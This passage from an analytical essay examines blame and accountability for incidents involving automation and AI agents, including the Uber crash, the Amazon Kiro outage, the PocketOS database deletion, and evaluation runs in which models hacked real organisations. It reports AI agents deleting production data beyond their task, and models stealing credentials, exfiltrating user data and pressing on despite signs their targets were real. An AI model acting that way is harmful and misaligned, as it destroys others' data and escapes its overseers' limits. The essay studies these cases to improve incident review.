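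Prosecutors divided responsibility much more sharply. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county, where Polk (2019) concluded in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Polk gave no reasons, and the NTSB did not finish its report for another eight months. The case then went back to the first office, which no longer had a conflict of interest because Uber was no longer a potential defendant. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* in the Arizona State Law Journal.

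In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor telling the judge she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging app on her company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car.

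The substitution test is inconclusive here. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its ban on phones. The real number was probably higher because Uber seldom checked, but it had 254 safety drivers in Tempe alone, so 18 cases don't show that a typical driver would have done the same. Uber's policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while driving, yet it dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the rest. The NTSB calls part of Vasquez's conduct deliberate, but it also describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when people supervise a machine that rarely fails. A reviewer using Marx's classes could argue for either at-risk behaviour or recklessness.

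*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discussed the crash before anyone was charged. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident over which they had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's main examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which newspapers reported as human error. Control-room staff made the accident worse by shutting off cooling pumps, but they had no direct reading of the water level in a critical tank and were misled when they inferred it from the level in another tank.

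Blame does not always fall on the operator. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the fault, and that investigators had spent months on it before the public heard about it. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form in the first days after a highly publicised accident, when there is a visible person who might have stepped in. Within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault.

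Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had more control than the staff at Three Mile Island, since she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road. But Uber had removed most of the other safeguards, and only she faced criminal charges. One can think she deserved some blame and still find this unfair. Uber later made changes that would have helped any driver that night: it put a second person back in each car, kept Volvo's braking switched on during tests and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away.

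### What operators of agents do

A person who supervises an agent has a job similar to Vasquez's, usually with less training. An agent's mistake can become an incident when the supervisor habitually approves actions without reading them, gives the agent production credentials (logins to the live systems customers depend on) or switches off approval prompts.

Approving without reading is the most clearly ordinary of these. The high approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't prove that they ignore its prompts, since most requests may be harmless. But research the NTSB reviewed suggests that people's attention fades, and fades faster when automation is better, because they seldom see it fail. The office manager who had stopped reading by mid-afternoon would therefore pass the substitution test. This is at-risk behaviour, and coaching alone probably won't change it much. Fewer prompts would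 help more, as would making a request to delete sixty-one folders look different from a request to rename one.

It's harder to say how common it is to give agents production credentials. Given how Railway's set-up process worked, many of its customers presumably had a token as broad as the one at PocketOS. An operator who doesn't know that an agent can use a powerful credential has made an error at most, but one who pastes it into the agent's instructions to save ten minutes has taken a shortcut.

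Switching off approval prompts could fall into any class, but it's usually a deliberate choice, so the class usually depends on what the operator knew. It's sensible on a disposable copy of a system, because the agent can't destroy anything that matters. On a live database, it's at-risk behaviour if the operator wrongly believes there are good backups, and reckless if the operator knows there are none and that customers depend on the data.

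A habit that everyone shares will always pass the substitution test. Operators have had only a few years to form common habits around agents, and there is no settled professional standard to judge those habits against. So when an operator passes the test, reviewers should look at the permissions and the harness, because the next person would probably do the same thing, but they shouldn't conclude that the habit is safe.

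Wachter and Pronovost's conditions are more useful for deciding when an employer may fairly punish someone. An employer whose staff face hundreds of prompts a day hasn't made careful reading easy, so it shouldn't discipline someone for missing one. But suppose a company makes narrow credentials as quick to obtain as broad ones, explains why they matter and checks everybody's use of them. If an engineer still keeps giving an agent broad credentials, a sanction seems fair, whether or not the agent has broken anything yet.

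### Amazon and Kiro

In December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

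Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event was very limited, affecting a tool that customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. Amazon also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

Excessive access may well have been a cause, but that doesn't rule out AI as another. Access explains why Kiro could delete a live environment, but not why it did. Gizmodo, which quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", observes that a person could have made the same error but that no person did. To support the word "coincidence", Amazon would need to show that engineers with the same access delete live environments about as readily as Kiro does, and its statement contains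 no such comparison.

"User error" could also mean an error by the engineer who ran Kiro or by whoever set up the permissions. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that this employee had broader permissions than expected, according to Briefly's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage*, disputes that anything was misconfigured. It cites the Financial Times as reporting that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them, gave them the same permissions, and did not require a check by a second person.

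The result of the substitution test depends on which account is right. If agents at Amazon routinely inherited an engineer's full access, most engineers would have been in the same position, and the error was in the company's default. If this engineer had unusual access that broke Amazon's rules, "user error" is a fairer description. The internal postmortem that the Financial Times mentions might show which is true, but Amazon didn't say in its public statement what the permissions were or who chose them.

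Amazon placed the fault with a user, but the rest of its response was better. The company named nobody, mentioned no punishment and made peer review compulsory for access to production systems, which protects against other engineers' mistakes as well as this one's. But Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame a user, and the result looks like a small moral crumple zone. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, notes Amazon's explanation but treats the agent's actions as central.

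In a later statement about outages on its shopping site, Amazon again denied that AI was the cause. It still blamed user error, in this case a mistake by one engineering team, but this time it conceded that its own systems had let the mistake spread further than it should have.

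## Responsibility shared among many hands

Amazon could at least look for the causes of its outages inside one company. When several companies contribute to an incident, each can blame the others, often correctly. The political theorist Thompson (1980) described a version of this difficulty in governments, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it's hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

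People often blame whoever is in charge, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson (2017) thinks both responses distort the idea of responsibility. In *Designing Responsibility*, he points out that if only the organisation is responsible, its members are either all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. He prefers to consider whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the outcome, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

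In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing and counted it as one of four barriers to accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, describe the other three: developers can dismiss errors by suggesting that bugs are unavoidable, people can blame the computer as if it were a moral actor, and companies can own and profit from software without being liable for the harm it does.

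### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum hoped to reverse this loss of accountability. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can be held accountable for what some machines do, because no one meets the conditions for blame.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias holds you responsible if you use a candle properly and burn your house down, but holds the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes, because you had no control over that. Machines that learn upset this division because neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what they will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a vehicle on Mars stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, uses them to judge the ground ahead, and drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't steer it there, and the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle was relying on pictures it had collected after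 landing.

That vehicle learns while it operates, whereas a language model's training is normally over before an agent starts work. Matthias's argument still applies, because it also relies on how people build neural networks. They train a network on examples and can test the result, but they can't look up what it has learned. Researchers can now identify a little of what a network has learned, but not enough to predict what an agent will do with a stranger's files. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that an agent's actions depend on several inputs, including the standing instructions, the user's request and the tools' output, so no single party controls them.

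Applied to agents, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone is to blame for a harm only if they helped cause it, could have foreseen it and had enough control to avoid it.
2. Every person or company that contributes to an agent incident lacks at least one of these.
3. The model itself can't bear blame.
4. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or live with the gap.

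### Three causes of one loss

Contributors to an agent incident are more likely to meet the causal condition for blame than either of the other two, but the problem is that too many of them do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand small firms let agents work near their live data for a year. At 400 of them, the agent can reach a credential that unlocks far more than it should. Half of all the firms use a host that carries out a delete command without asking for confirmation. At 2% of the firms, the agent tries to delete something it shouldn't. A firm loses its data only if all three conditions hold, so if the conditions are unrelated, the expected number of losses is

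1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 4.

The losses fall to zero if the firms narrow their credentials, if the hosts add a confirmation step, or if the model never makes the mistake. The broad credentials, the missing confirmation step and the model's mistake are therefore each a but-for cause of every loss, meaning that the loss would not have happened without it. The firms, the hosts and the model developer could each have prevented 100% of the harm, so the preventable shares add up to 300%. Partial fixes overlap too. Halving any one of the three rates prevents two losses, but halving all three prevents three and a half rather than six.

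One method, which economists call the Shapley value, makes the shares add up to 100%. It takes every order in which the three parties could act and averages the losses each party prevents. Whoever acts first prevents all four losses and leaves nothing for the other two to prevent, so each party gets a third of the credit. But each would still get a third if the credentials took five minutes to fix and the model took a year of research, so a reviewer can't use the split to judge who behaved worse.

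Thompson also distinguishes being one of the causes of a disaster from being *the* cause. To single one out, people have to judge what they expect of somebody in that position. An oil executive who neglected his duty may count as one of the most important causes of a spill, even if he contributed less to it than the workers on the rig did. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that investigators will seldom find a single culprit in a network of agents, but that the balance of blame could shift if they can show that somebody ran agents under negligent policies.

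The but-for test also fails when something else would have caused the same harm. If the agent would have found a second powerful credential in another file had the first not been there, whoever left the first can truthfully say that the loss would have happened anyway. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, avoid this by using a test from legal theory, under which a condition is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that were present and together enough for the harm. The first credential, the missing confirmation step and the agent's mistake form such a set. The set would not have been enough without the first credential, so that credential counts as a cause.

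Thompson rejects the broader excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because if it excused one person, it would excuse everyone, and nobody would be responsible. If the excuse were valid, an integrator could say that a rival's harness would have passed on the same command, and the rival could say the same about the integrator.

### The PocketOS deletion

The real case had all three of these conditions and a fourth, the location of the backups. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted the day after the deletion.

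On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a mismatched credential and responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token from a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups there too, so one request deleted both in nine seconds. The newest copy PocketOS could find elsewhere was three months old.

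On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, had connected with Crane. Railway had separate disaster backups at another site, but Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen. Crane says he publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quotes a shocked reply. None of these accounts explains why a 30-minute repair was not finished until Sunday.

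Thompson advises describing an outcome precisely before looking for someone responsible, which helps here. The agent's mistake and the broad token largely explain why the database was deleted, but not why the rental firms had to work without it on Saturday, when a usable copy existed. A review limited to why the agent deleted the volume would miss the delay in restoring the data, which was probably the easiest problem to fix.

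Each of the four companies could have changed something that mattered.

| Party | What it could have changed | What it said in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (operator) | Kept the token out of the agent's reach, and a recent backup with another company | Crane would never have stored the token had he known what it unlocked |
| Cursor (integrator) | Made the harness block destructive requests or pause for approval | No public statement found by Tom's Hardware |
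| Anthropic (model developer) | Trained the model to stop and ask when a credential fails | No public statement found by Tom's Hardware |
| Railway (infrastructure supplier) | Delayed deletion on every route, made narrow tokens the default, told support staff about the disaster backups | Admitted the first two weaknesses, fixed the first and promised to look again at the second |

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) noted that Cursor and Anthropic had been silent after the recovery. Leib had asked both companies for comment.

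Crane and Railway disagree about the tokens. Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds, one of which covers a single project and can be restricted to one environment. Railway seems to be right that narrower tokens existed. But only one item on Abdelwahab's list, a login system meant for outside apps, can limit a token to one kind of action, such as changing domains. A token for managing PocketOS's live domains would presumably have needed access to the live environment, so even a token restricted to that environment might have been able to delete the database.

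The rules that PocketOS and Cursor had given the agent are also less clear than they seem. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it quoted a rule that forbids destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asks for them. But deleting a volume at Railway isn't a Git command. Crane calls the agent's answer a confession, though the model wrote it only afterwards, because he asked. He is more convincing when he says that such rules are advice to a model and that enforcement has to happen elsewhere, such as in the host's token system.

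He attributed the event to failures by Cursor, by Railway and in backup design, and left Anthropic's part for a later post. Railway's chief executive told Leib that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had used an old route that lacked the usual delay. With that phrase he blamed both the customer and the machine, although he conceded Railway's share in the rest of the sentence. Abdelwahab wrote that "a next word predictor" will do what a next word predictor does. Nissenbaum would have recognised the chief executive's remark as blaming the computer and Abdelwahab's as a new version of the claim that bugs are unavoidable.

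Many people online blamed Crane, according to Baba Aissa's *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (2026). He was the only visible person who might have prevented the loss, and a moral crumple zone tends to form around such a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) calls responsibility for agents a central unresolved challenge and distinguishes how people assign blame from how they should assign it. The reaction to Crane is evidence only about how people assign blame.

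Neither Cursor nor Railway could see the whole arrangement. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes many AI products as the joint work of separate companies, connected by the data that flows between them. It uses the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what one company can see of the others in its chain. PocketOS was a customer of both Cursor and Railway, but it didn't know what the token could do. Railway received what looked like a normal request. Some of the rental firms had probably never heard of Railway or Anthropic.

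### Foresight and control

Presumably nobody at the four companies could have predicted that this agent would delete this volume on that Friday, but Thompson doesn't think blame requires such a specific prediction. He doesn't accept ignorance as an excuse if it is deliberate or negligent, and he thinks an executive who couldn't have foreseen one subordinate's act may still have had good reason to expect mistakes of that kind.

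All four companies had shown that they expected mistakes of this kind. Railway let people undo deletions on its website, which would be pointless if every deletion were deliberate. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, described guardrails that could stop tool calls from destroying live systems. Crane had written safety rules into the project's settings. Anthropic's internal log of agent mistakes includes deletions that went further than the user may have wanted. Even Matthias allows, in a footnote, that the maker of an unpredictable learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

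Braham and van Hees require less control than Matthias does. In their account, a person must have had a reasonable alternative that would have made their own conduct less likely to contribute to the harm, but need not have been able to prevent the harm altogether. Railway could have delayed the deletion even though it couldn't control the agent, and Crane could have moved the token even though he couldn't inspect the model's training. At least some contributors to the PocketOS incident therefore met all three conditions, so the second premise is false in that case. How much blame each deserves is a separate question, because not knowing what the token unlocked is a better excuse for Crane than it would be for the company that designed it.

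The premise looks more plausible when a fault comes from training, as with the combination of changes that may have made GPT-4o too flattering. If the people who made those changes had tested them properly and had no reason to expect the combination to go wrong, it would be hard to blame any of them. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void, in which everyone acts on a false but justified belief. They once argued that such voids were too peculiar to worry about in committees, but concede that the argument is less convincing elsewhere.

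Thompson thinks the harm a large organisation causes can be greater than the sum of what its members are individually to blame for. Ibo van de Poel and colleagues (2012) reserve the term "problem of many hands" for a more extreme case, in which a collective is morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Their definition fits a government department better than it fits PocketOS and its suppliers, who never acted together as a group. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that writers use "responsibility gap" both for a group whose members aren't individually responsible and for a machine that isn't a moral agent, so two people who agree that there is a gap may mean different things.

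Braham and van Hees call it a void when nobody is responsible for some feature of an outcome, and fragmentation when the responsible people are responsible for different features. In their example, a hiring committee's vote is tied between Alice and Ben, who are theorists, and Charlie, an econometrician, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. The member who voted for Alice helped to bring about the hiring of a theorist but not the hiring of a man, while the member who voted for Charlie helped to bring about the hiring of a man but not the hiring of a theorist.

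According to the theorem, a way of making decisions can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if one participant is a dictator, able to force any outcome whatever the others do. No company in an agent's supply chain has that power. Anyone who wants to rule out voids must therefore accept that responsibility will sometimes fragment, and Braham and van Hees accept this. In the PocketOS case, Railway would answer for the lack of a delay and Crane for the lack of a second backup, but neither would answer for the whole loss. The theorem is only a guide here, because it assumes that the participants know the relevant facts, and Crane didn't know what the token could do. It also doesn't establish how often voids and fragmentation will occur in practice.

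The third premise is that a model can't bear blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues that it will be useful to have ways of holding an AI itself accountable, or some entity associated with it. The argument concerns agents whose owner can't be found, perhaps because the owner has died or is hiding behind shell companies. The PocketOS incident involved four identifiable companies, so blaming the model would mostly have taken attention away from them. It's also unclear what blaming the model would achieve, since reprimanding it in one customer's chat doesn't affect the copies working for other customers. For incidents like this one, the third premise seems right, and the gap argument fails because of the second.

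### Blame, liability, explanation and repair

Even if the argument had succeeded and nobody was to blame, the rental firms would still want their bookings back. Matthias says that he discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes this easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns against treating responsibility as only legal liability, and it should not be treated as only blame either.

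Blame is a judgement that somebody acted badly, so it depends on what they knew and could have done. Liability is a legal duty to bear the cost, and the law can impose it on people who did nothing wrong. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can spread the cost through taxes and insurance. Crane said he had contacted lawyers, and whether anyone owes PocketOS money may depend more on its contracts than on who was careless. Matthias's later view is that closing the gap is also partly a matter of power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that it means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

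The duty to explain belongs to whoever has the information. Railway met much of this duty with a detailed post that included embarrassing admissions, though it left out the delay in recovery. Crane's account is long and specific but one-sided. Without admitting fault, Cursor could have explained why its guardrails didn't stop the request, and Anthropic could have said whether the model had done anything similar in testing.

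The duty to repair includes helping the people who were hurt and changing the conditions that hurt them, and different parties can be responsible for each. Crane helped the rental firms on Saturday, although he considered himself a victim. Railway restored the data and changed how deletion works.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) similarly divides the gap into four. In a culpability gap, nobody is an appropriate target for blame. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain to others what the system did, and in a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from their institutions. In an active responsibility gap, people don't know about their duty to prevent harm or can't fulfil it. Closing one gap doesn't close the rest. For example, a court could settle who pays PocketOS without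 anybody learning why the agent looked for another token.

*AUDITA* (2026) applies this division to agents and proposes detailed, certified records of what they do, aimed at the gaps in culpability and public accountability. Such records would help establish what happened, but they wouldn't settle what each party ought to have done. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), on an open-source agent, gives an example in which a user asks the agent to organise some project materials and send an update, and it sends confidential information to the wrong group. Even with a perfect record of every step, people could still disagree about whether to fault the vague request, the agent's plan, the plug-in that fetched the files or the settings that allowed the message. The people whose information leaked would also still need to know whom to approach.

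### Whether blameless review widens the gap

A blameless review leaves the culpability gap open, which is a real drawback if somebody deserves blame. Thompson's criticism is more damaging because he argues that leaving individuals out can also make the repairs less effective.

His example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commissioners interviewed hundreds of people and said they did not aim to assign individual blame. One of the two chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson thinks that avoiding individual blame weakened the report. The report blames a "failure of imagination", from which no particular official could learn what to do. It also says that information "was not shared" without identifying who failed to share it, so a reader can't work out which job to redesign. Several recommendations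 did give specific duties to specific officials, but they were only loosely connected to the analysis.

Thompson wants reviewers to find out who made which decision and what alternatives they had, because otherwise they can't tell a bad choice from a badly designed job. He doesn't insist on publishing names. Good software postmortems already investigate decisions this way, and GitLab's did so without naming its engineer. A line like "An over-broad token was present" would be useless in a postmortem. Reviewers need to know that somebody at PocketOS created the token to manage domains, that Railway's set-up process steered them towards the broadest kind, and that they got no warning about what else it could do.

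The commission on the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico is a closer precedent because the spill involved several companies. It too avoided assigning specific blame, but it traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, including a cementing procedure with known flaws, a certification step that Transocean skipped, and confusion on the rig about who was in charge. The commission also found that many of the riskier decisions had saved the companies time and money. A blameless review of an agent incident could likewise avoid blaming individuals while stating which company made each decision and what it gained.

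Thompson proposes "prospective design responsibility", in which reviewers study a past failure mainly to prevent the next one, then name particular people to watch over the weak part of the system. If the same thing happens again, everyone knows who was supposed to prevent it. He admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by adding more hands, but the new ones have precise duties. An action item with an owner applies the same idea on a smaller scale. It fills the active responsibility gap and makes later blame fairer, because an owner who ignored the item can't claim not to have known about it. It works only if somebody checks that the owner has done the work.

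Crane ended his post with five demands, including confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, and backups stored away from the data they protect. They are sensible, but all five are addressed to vendors. A blameless postmortem would have added at least one action for PocketOS, such as keeping a recent copy of the database with a different company. It would also have given each item an owner, but Crane could assign work only to his own staff, not to Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. Railway made its changes voluntarily.

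## Blamelessness between companies

Cursor and Anthropic might have explained their part in the PocketOS deletion if they had known that nobody would blame them. But it isn't obvious who could have promised them that, or what the promise would have covered.

GitLab could protect its engineer because an employer decides whether to discipline its staff. Companies mostly threaten each other with lawsuits, lost contracts and public criticism. A customer can agree not to sue its supplier, but the supplier can't make that decision for the customer. Neither can give up somebody else's claim, so if the surveyors and the company that sold them the agent forgave each other, any claim the homeowner has over the missing survey would remain.

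### Promises with money behind them

In construction, a client and builders can sign an alliance contract, in which they share the risks and rewards of the whole project and agree not to assign blame, according to guidance from the Australian Department of Infrastructure. They usually also release each other from liability, even for negligence, unless one of them commits a "wilful default" or becomes insolvent, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson. In one alliance described by Architectural Record, the release covered any mistake made in good faith, "whether negligent or not".

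This is roughly a just culture for companies. The members also have a financial reason not to blame each other, because they have already agreed to share the costs and none of them gains much by proving that another caused an overrun.

American law makes a similar promise compulsory for rocket launches. US federal regulations (eCFR) require a launch company, its customers and all their contractors to waive claims against each other "regardless of fault". Each pays for damage to its own property and injuries to its own employees. The waiver doesn't affect claims by outsiders, such as a farmer whose barn is destroyed by a falling booster. The launch statute (GovInfo) requires the launch company to have insurance or enough money to cover the maximum probable loss from those claims.

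Neither company in the following case mentions terms like these in its account of what happened.

### Three incidents in six runs

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests for anything similar. On 30 July, it published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

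Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, builds some of these simulations and helps run them. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models came across real organisations and treated them as part of the exercise.

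Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, the model had gained unauthorised access to somebody's systems. Those six runs made up three incidents, each involving a different model and a different organisation:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 got into the systems of a company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm.
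- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful code on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it before the site removed it. One of these systems belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The review started on Thursday 23 July, and Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By Friday it had identified the three incidents. On Monday 27 July it sent notices to Irregular and the three organisations. It reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third when it published. The response was quick once the search began, but the earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody had read the records closely enough to find them.

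Anthropic's July report attributes the incidents to conditions on both sides.

| Factor | Whose it was |
|---|---|
| The prompt told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look | Anthropic |
| The models ran without the safeguards that block attacks in released versions, so that the tests could measure their full ability | Anthropic |
| Two of the models carried on despite signs that their targets were real | Anthropic, which trained them |
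| A fictional company shared its name with a real website | Irregular, which chose the name |
| The machines had a live internet connection | A misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection |
| Checking every connection beforehand, watching the logs live or reading the records more thoroughly could have caught the problem | Both |

The row about the internet connection is the vaguest, because Anthropic doesn't explain what each company thought the other had agreed to. Anthropic had not attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular, but journalists soon did, including Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*.

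### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

Near the end of the report, Anthropic says that many factors contributed but that, consistent with a blameless postmortem culture, it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic accepts a duty to make the fixes, but "as if" means that it isn't claiming to have been the only one at fault. It leaves open who was to blame and who, if anyone, should pay.

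This is a good way to approach repairs when either company could have prevented the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company checking before a test that the machines are offline misses an open connection one time in ten. If Anthropic and Irregular both check and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss it one time in a hundred. If each leaves the check to the other, they will miss it every time. But Anthropic and Irregular shared a misunderstanding, and if both had checked the set-up against the same wrong description, the second check would have added nothing.

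Most of the actions Anthropic lists are its own to take, unlike Crane's demands after the PocketOS deletion. Anthropic says it will secure every part of its testing process (including its links with partners), monitor transcripts continuously and improve its tools for investigating them. It also promises stricter assurance work with its vendors.

But Irregular also tested OpenAI's models, and Anthropic could have fixed everything on its own side without making those tests safer. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told it on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests and broken into a real website.

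Meta took a different approach on 5 August, when it announced that one of its models had attacked another company. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the attack to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed. A week earlier, Irregular had thanked Anthropic for its "collaboration and transparency" in a comment for Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By August Irregular also had a third customer's incident to explain, so its reply to Meta isn't clear evidence that blame made it defensive.

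Even after the supplier was named, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent a letter asking about Meta's own safeguards, including how Meta decides to reduce a model's guardrails for testing.

### Who gets to be blameless

Anthropic and Irregular can be generous about each other's mistakes, but other organisations suffered the harm. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that these organisations never consented to the tests, and that neither Irregular nor its customers have said whether any of them is considering legal action. They also depended on Anthropic to tell them that anything had happened. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and looked at it only after an unrelated event.

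In Anthropic's defence, it contacted the organisations before it went public, kept their names out of the report and didn't ask them to accept its view of events. By acting as if it alone were responsible, it also spares them having to work out which company to approach. But they had no say in how Anthropic described what had happened to them, and the first description was incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, reports that Opus 4.7 had also downloaded the email addresses of all the website's users, collected their chat histories and deleted an account. The website's owner might have found some of this in its own records once alerted.

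The July report also judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in how the model itself behaves. That judgement affects who looks responsible, since Irregular can share the blame for an operational failure, but only Anthropic trained the models. Anthropic also had a financial interest in the judgement because it was preparing for a stock-market listing that Nolan says was expected to value it at more than $1 trillion.

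Anthropic soon revised its judgement. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had been biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and reckless about causing harm. It conceded that its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, given that it was relying on what they had written.

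By then Anthropic had also found contributing factors that Irregular was not responsible for. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that teach a model to accept limits and one without. It released the version without them, which its employees found more usable, and now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake. In a fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up eight times. A fault in Anthropic's own harness blocked the first attempt, and the model went on to break into an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information.

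Anthropic deserves credit for publishing corrections that made it look worse. But its first search had missed the fourth incident, which it found only while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. An upcoming outside review gives a company a good reason to search its records again.

A more general objection is that a company gives up nothing by forgiving itself, whereas an employer that forgives an engineer gives something up and hopes for a fuller account in return. The argument for blamelessness partly applies to companies, because they know most about their own part in a failure and keep quiet when they are afraid. But they mostly fear lawsuits and losing customers, and a partner's promise to be polite doesn't protect them from either.

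It's also harder to assume that a company did its best with what it knew. A decision that saves the company time or money can make commercial sense and still be unfair to the people who bear the risk. Reviewers should therefore reserve the assumption of good faith for individual employees, because it is meant to relieve their fear of punishment. For companies, the commission on the 2010 oil spill is a better model.

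### Irregular's account

Irregular published its findings on Friday 14 August in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. The paper concentrates on the website that shared a name with a fictional company. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real business, and Irregular attributes the failure to "human oversight". The problem occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, in logs already full of simulated attacks. Irregular disabled the evaluation and says it will do more manual review. It also wants a more systematic check of names before every run.

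CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the post is unsigned. Security specialists criticised the post. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that it had no dates, no named owners for the fixes and no criteria that outsiders could use to check them. He also found three different explanations for the shared name: the check had failed, the website was too obscure to find, or somebody might have registered the name later. Rechecking names before each run would directly address only the last.

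"Human oversight" is the kind of finding Etsy's facilitator rejected when Phil said he hadn't been paying attention. Irregular is right not to name its engineers. But it doesn't say what the name check involved or why someone might reasonably have thought it was enough, so other testing companies can't learn much from the mistake.

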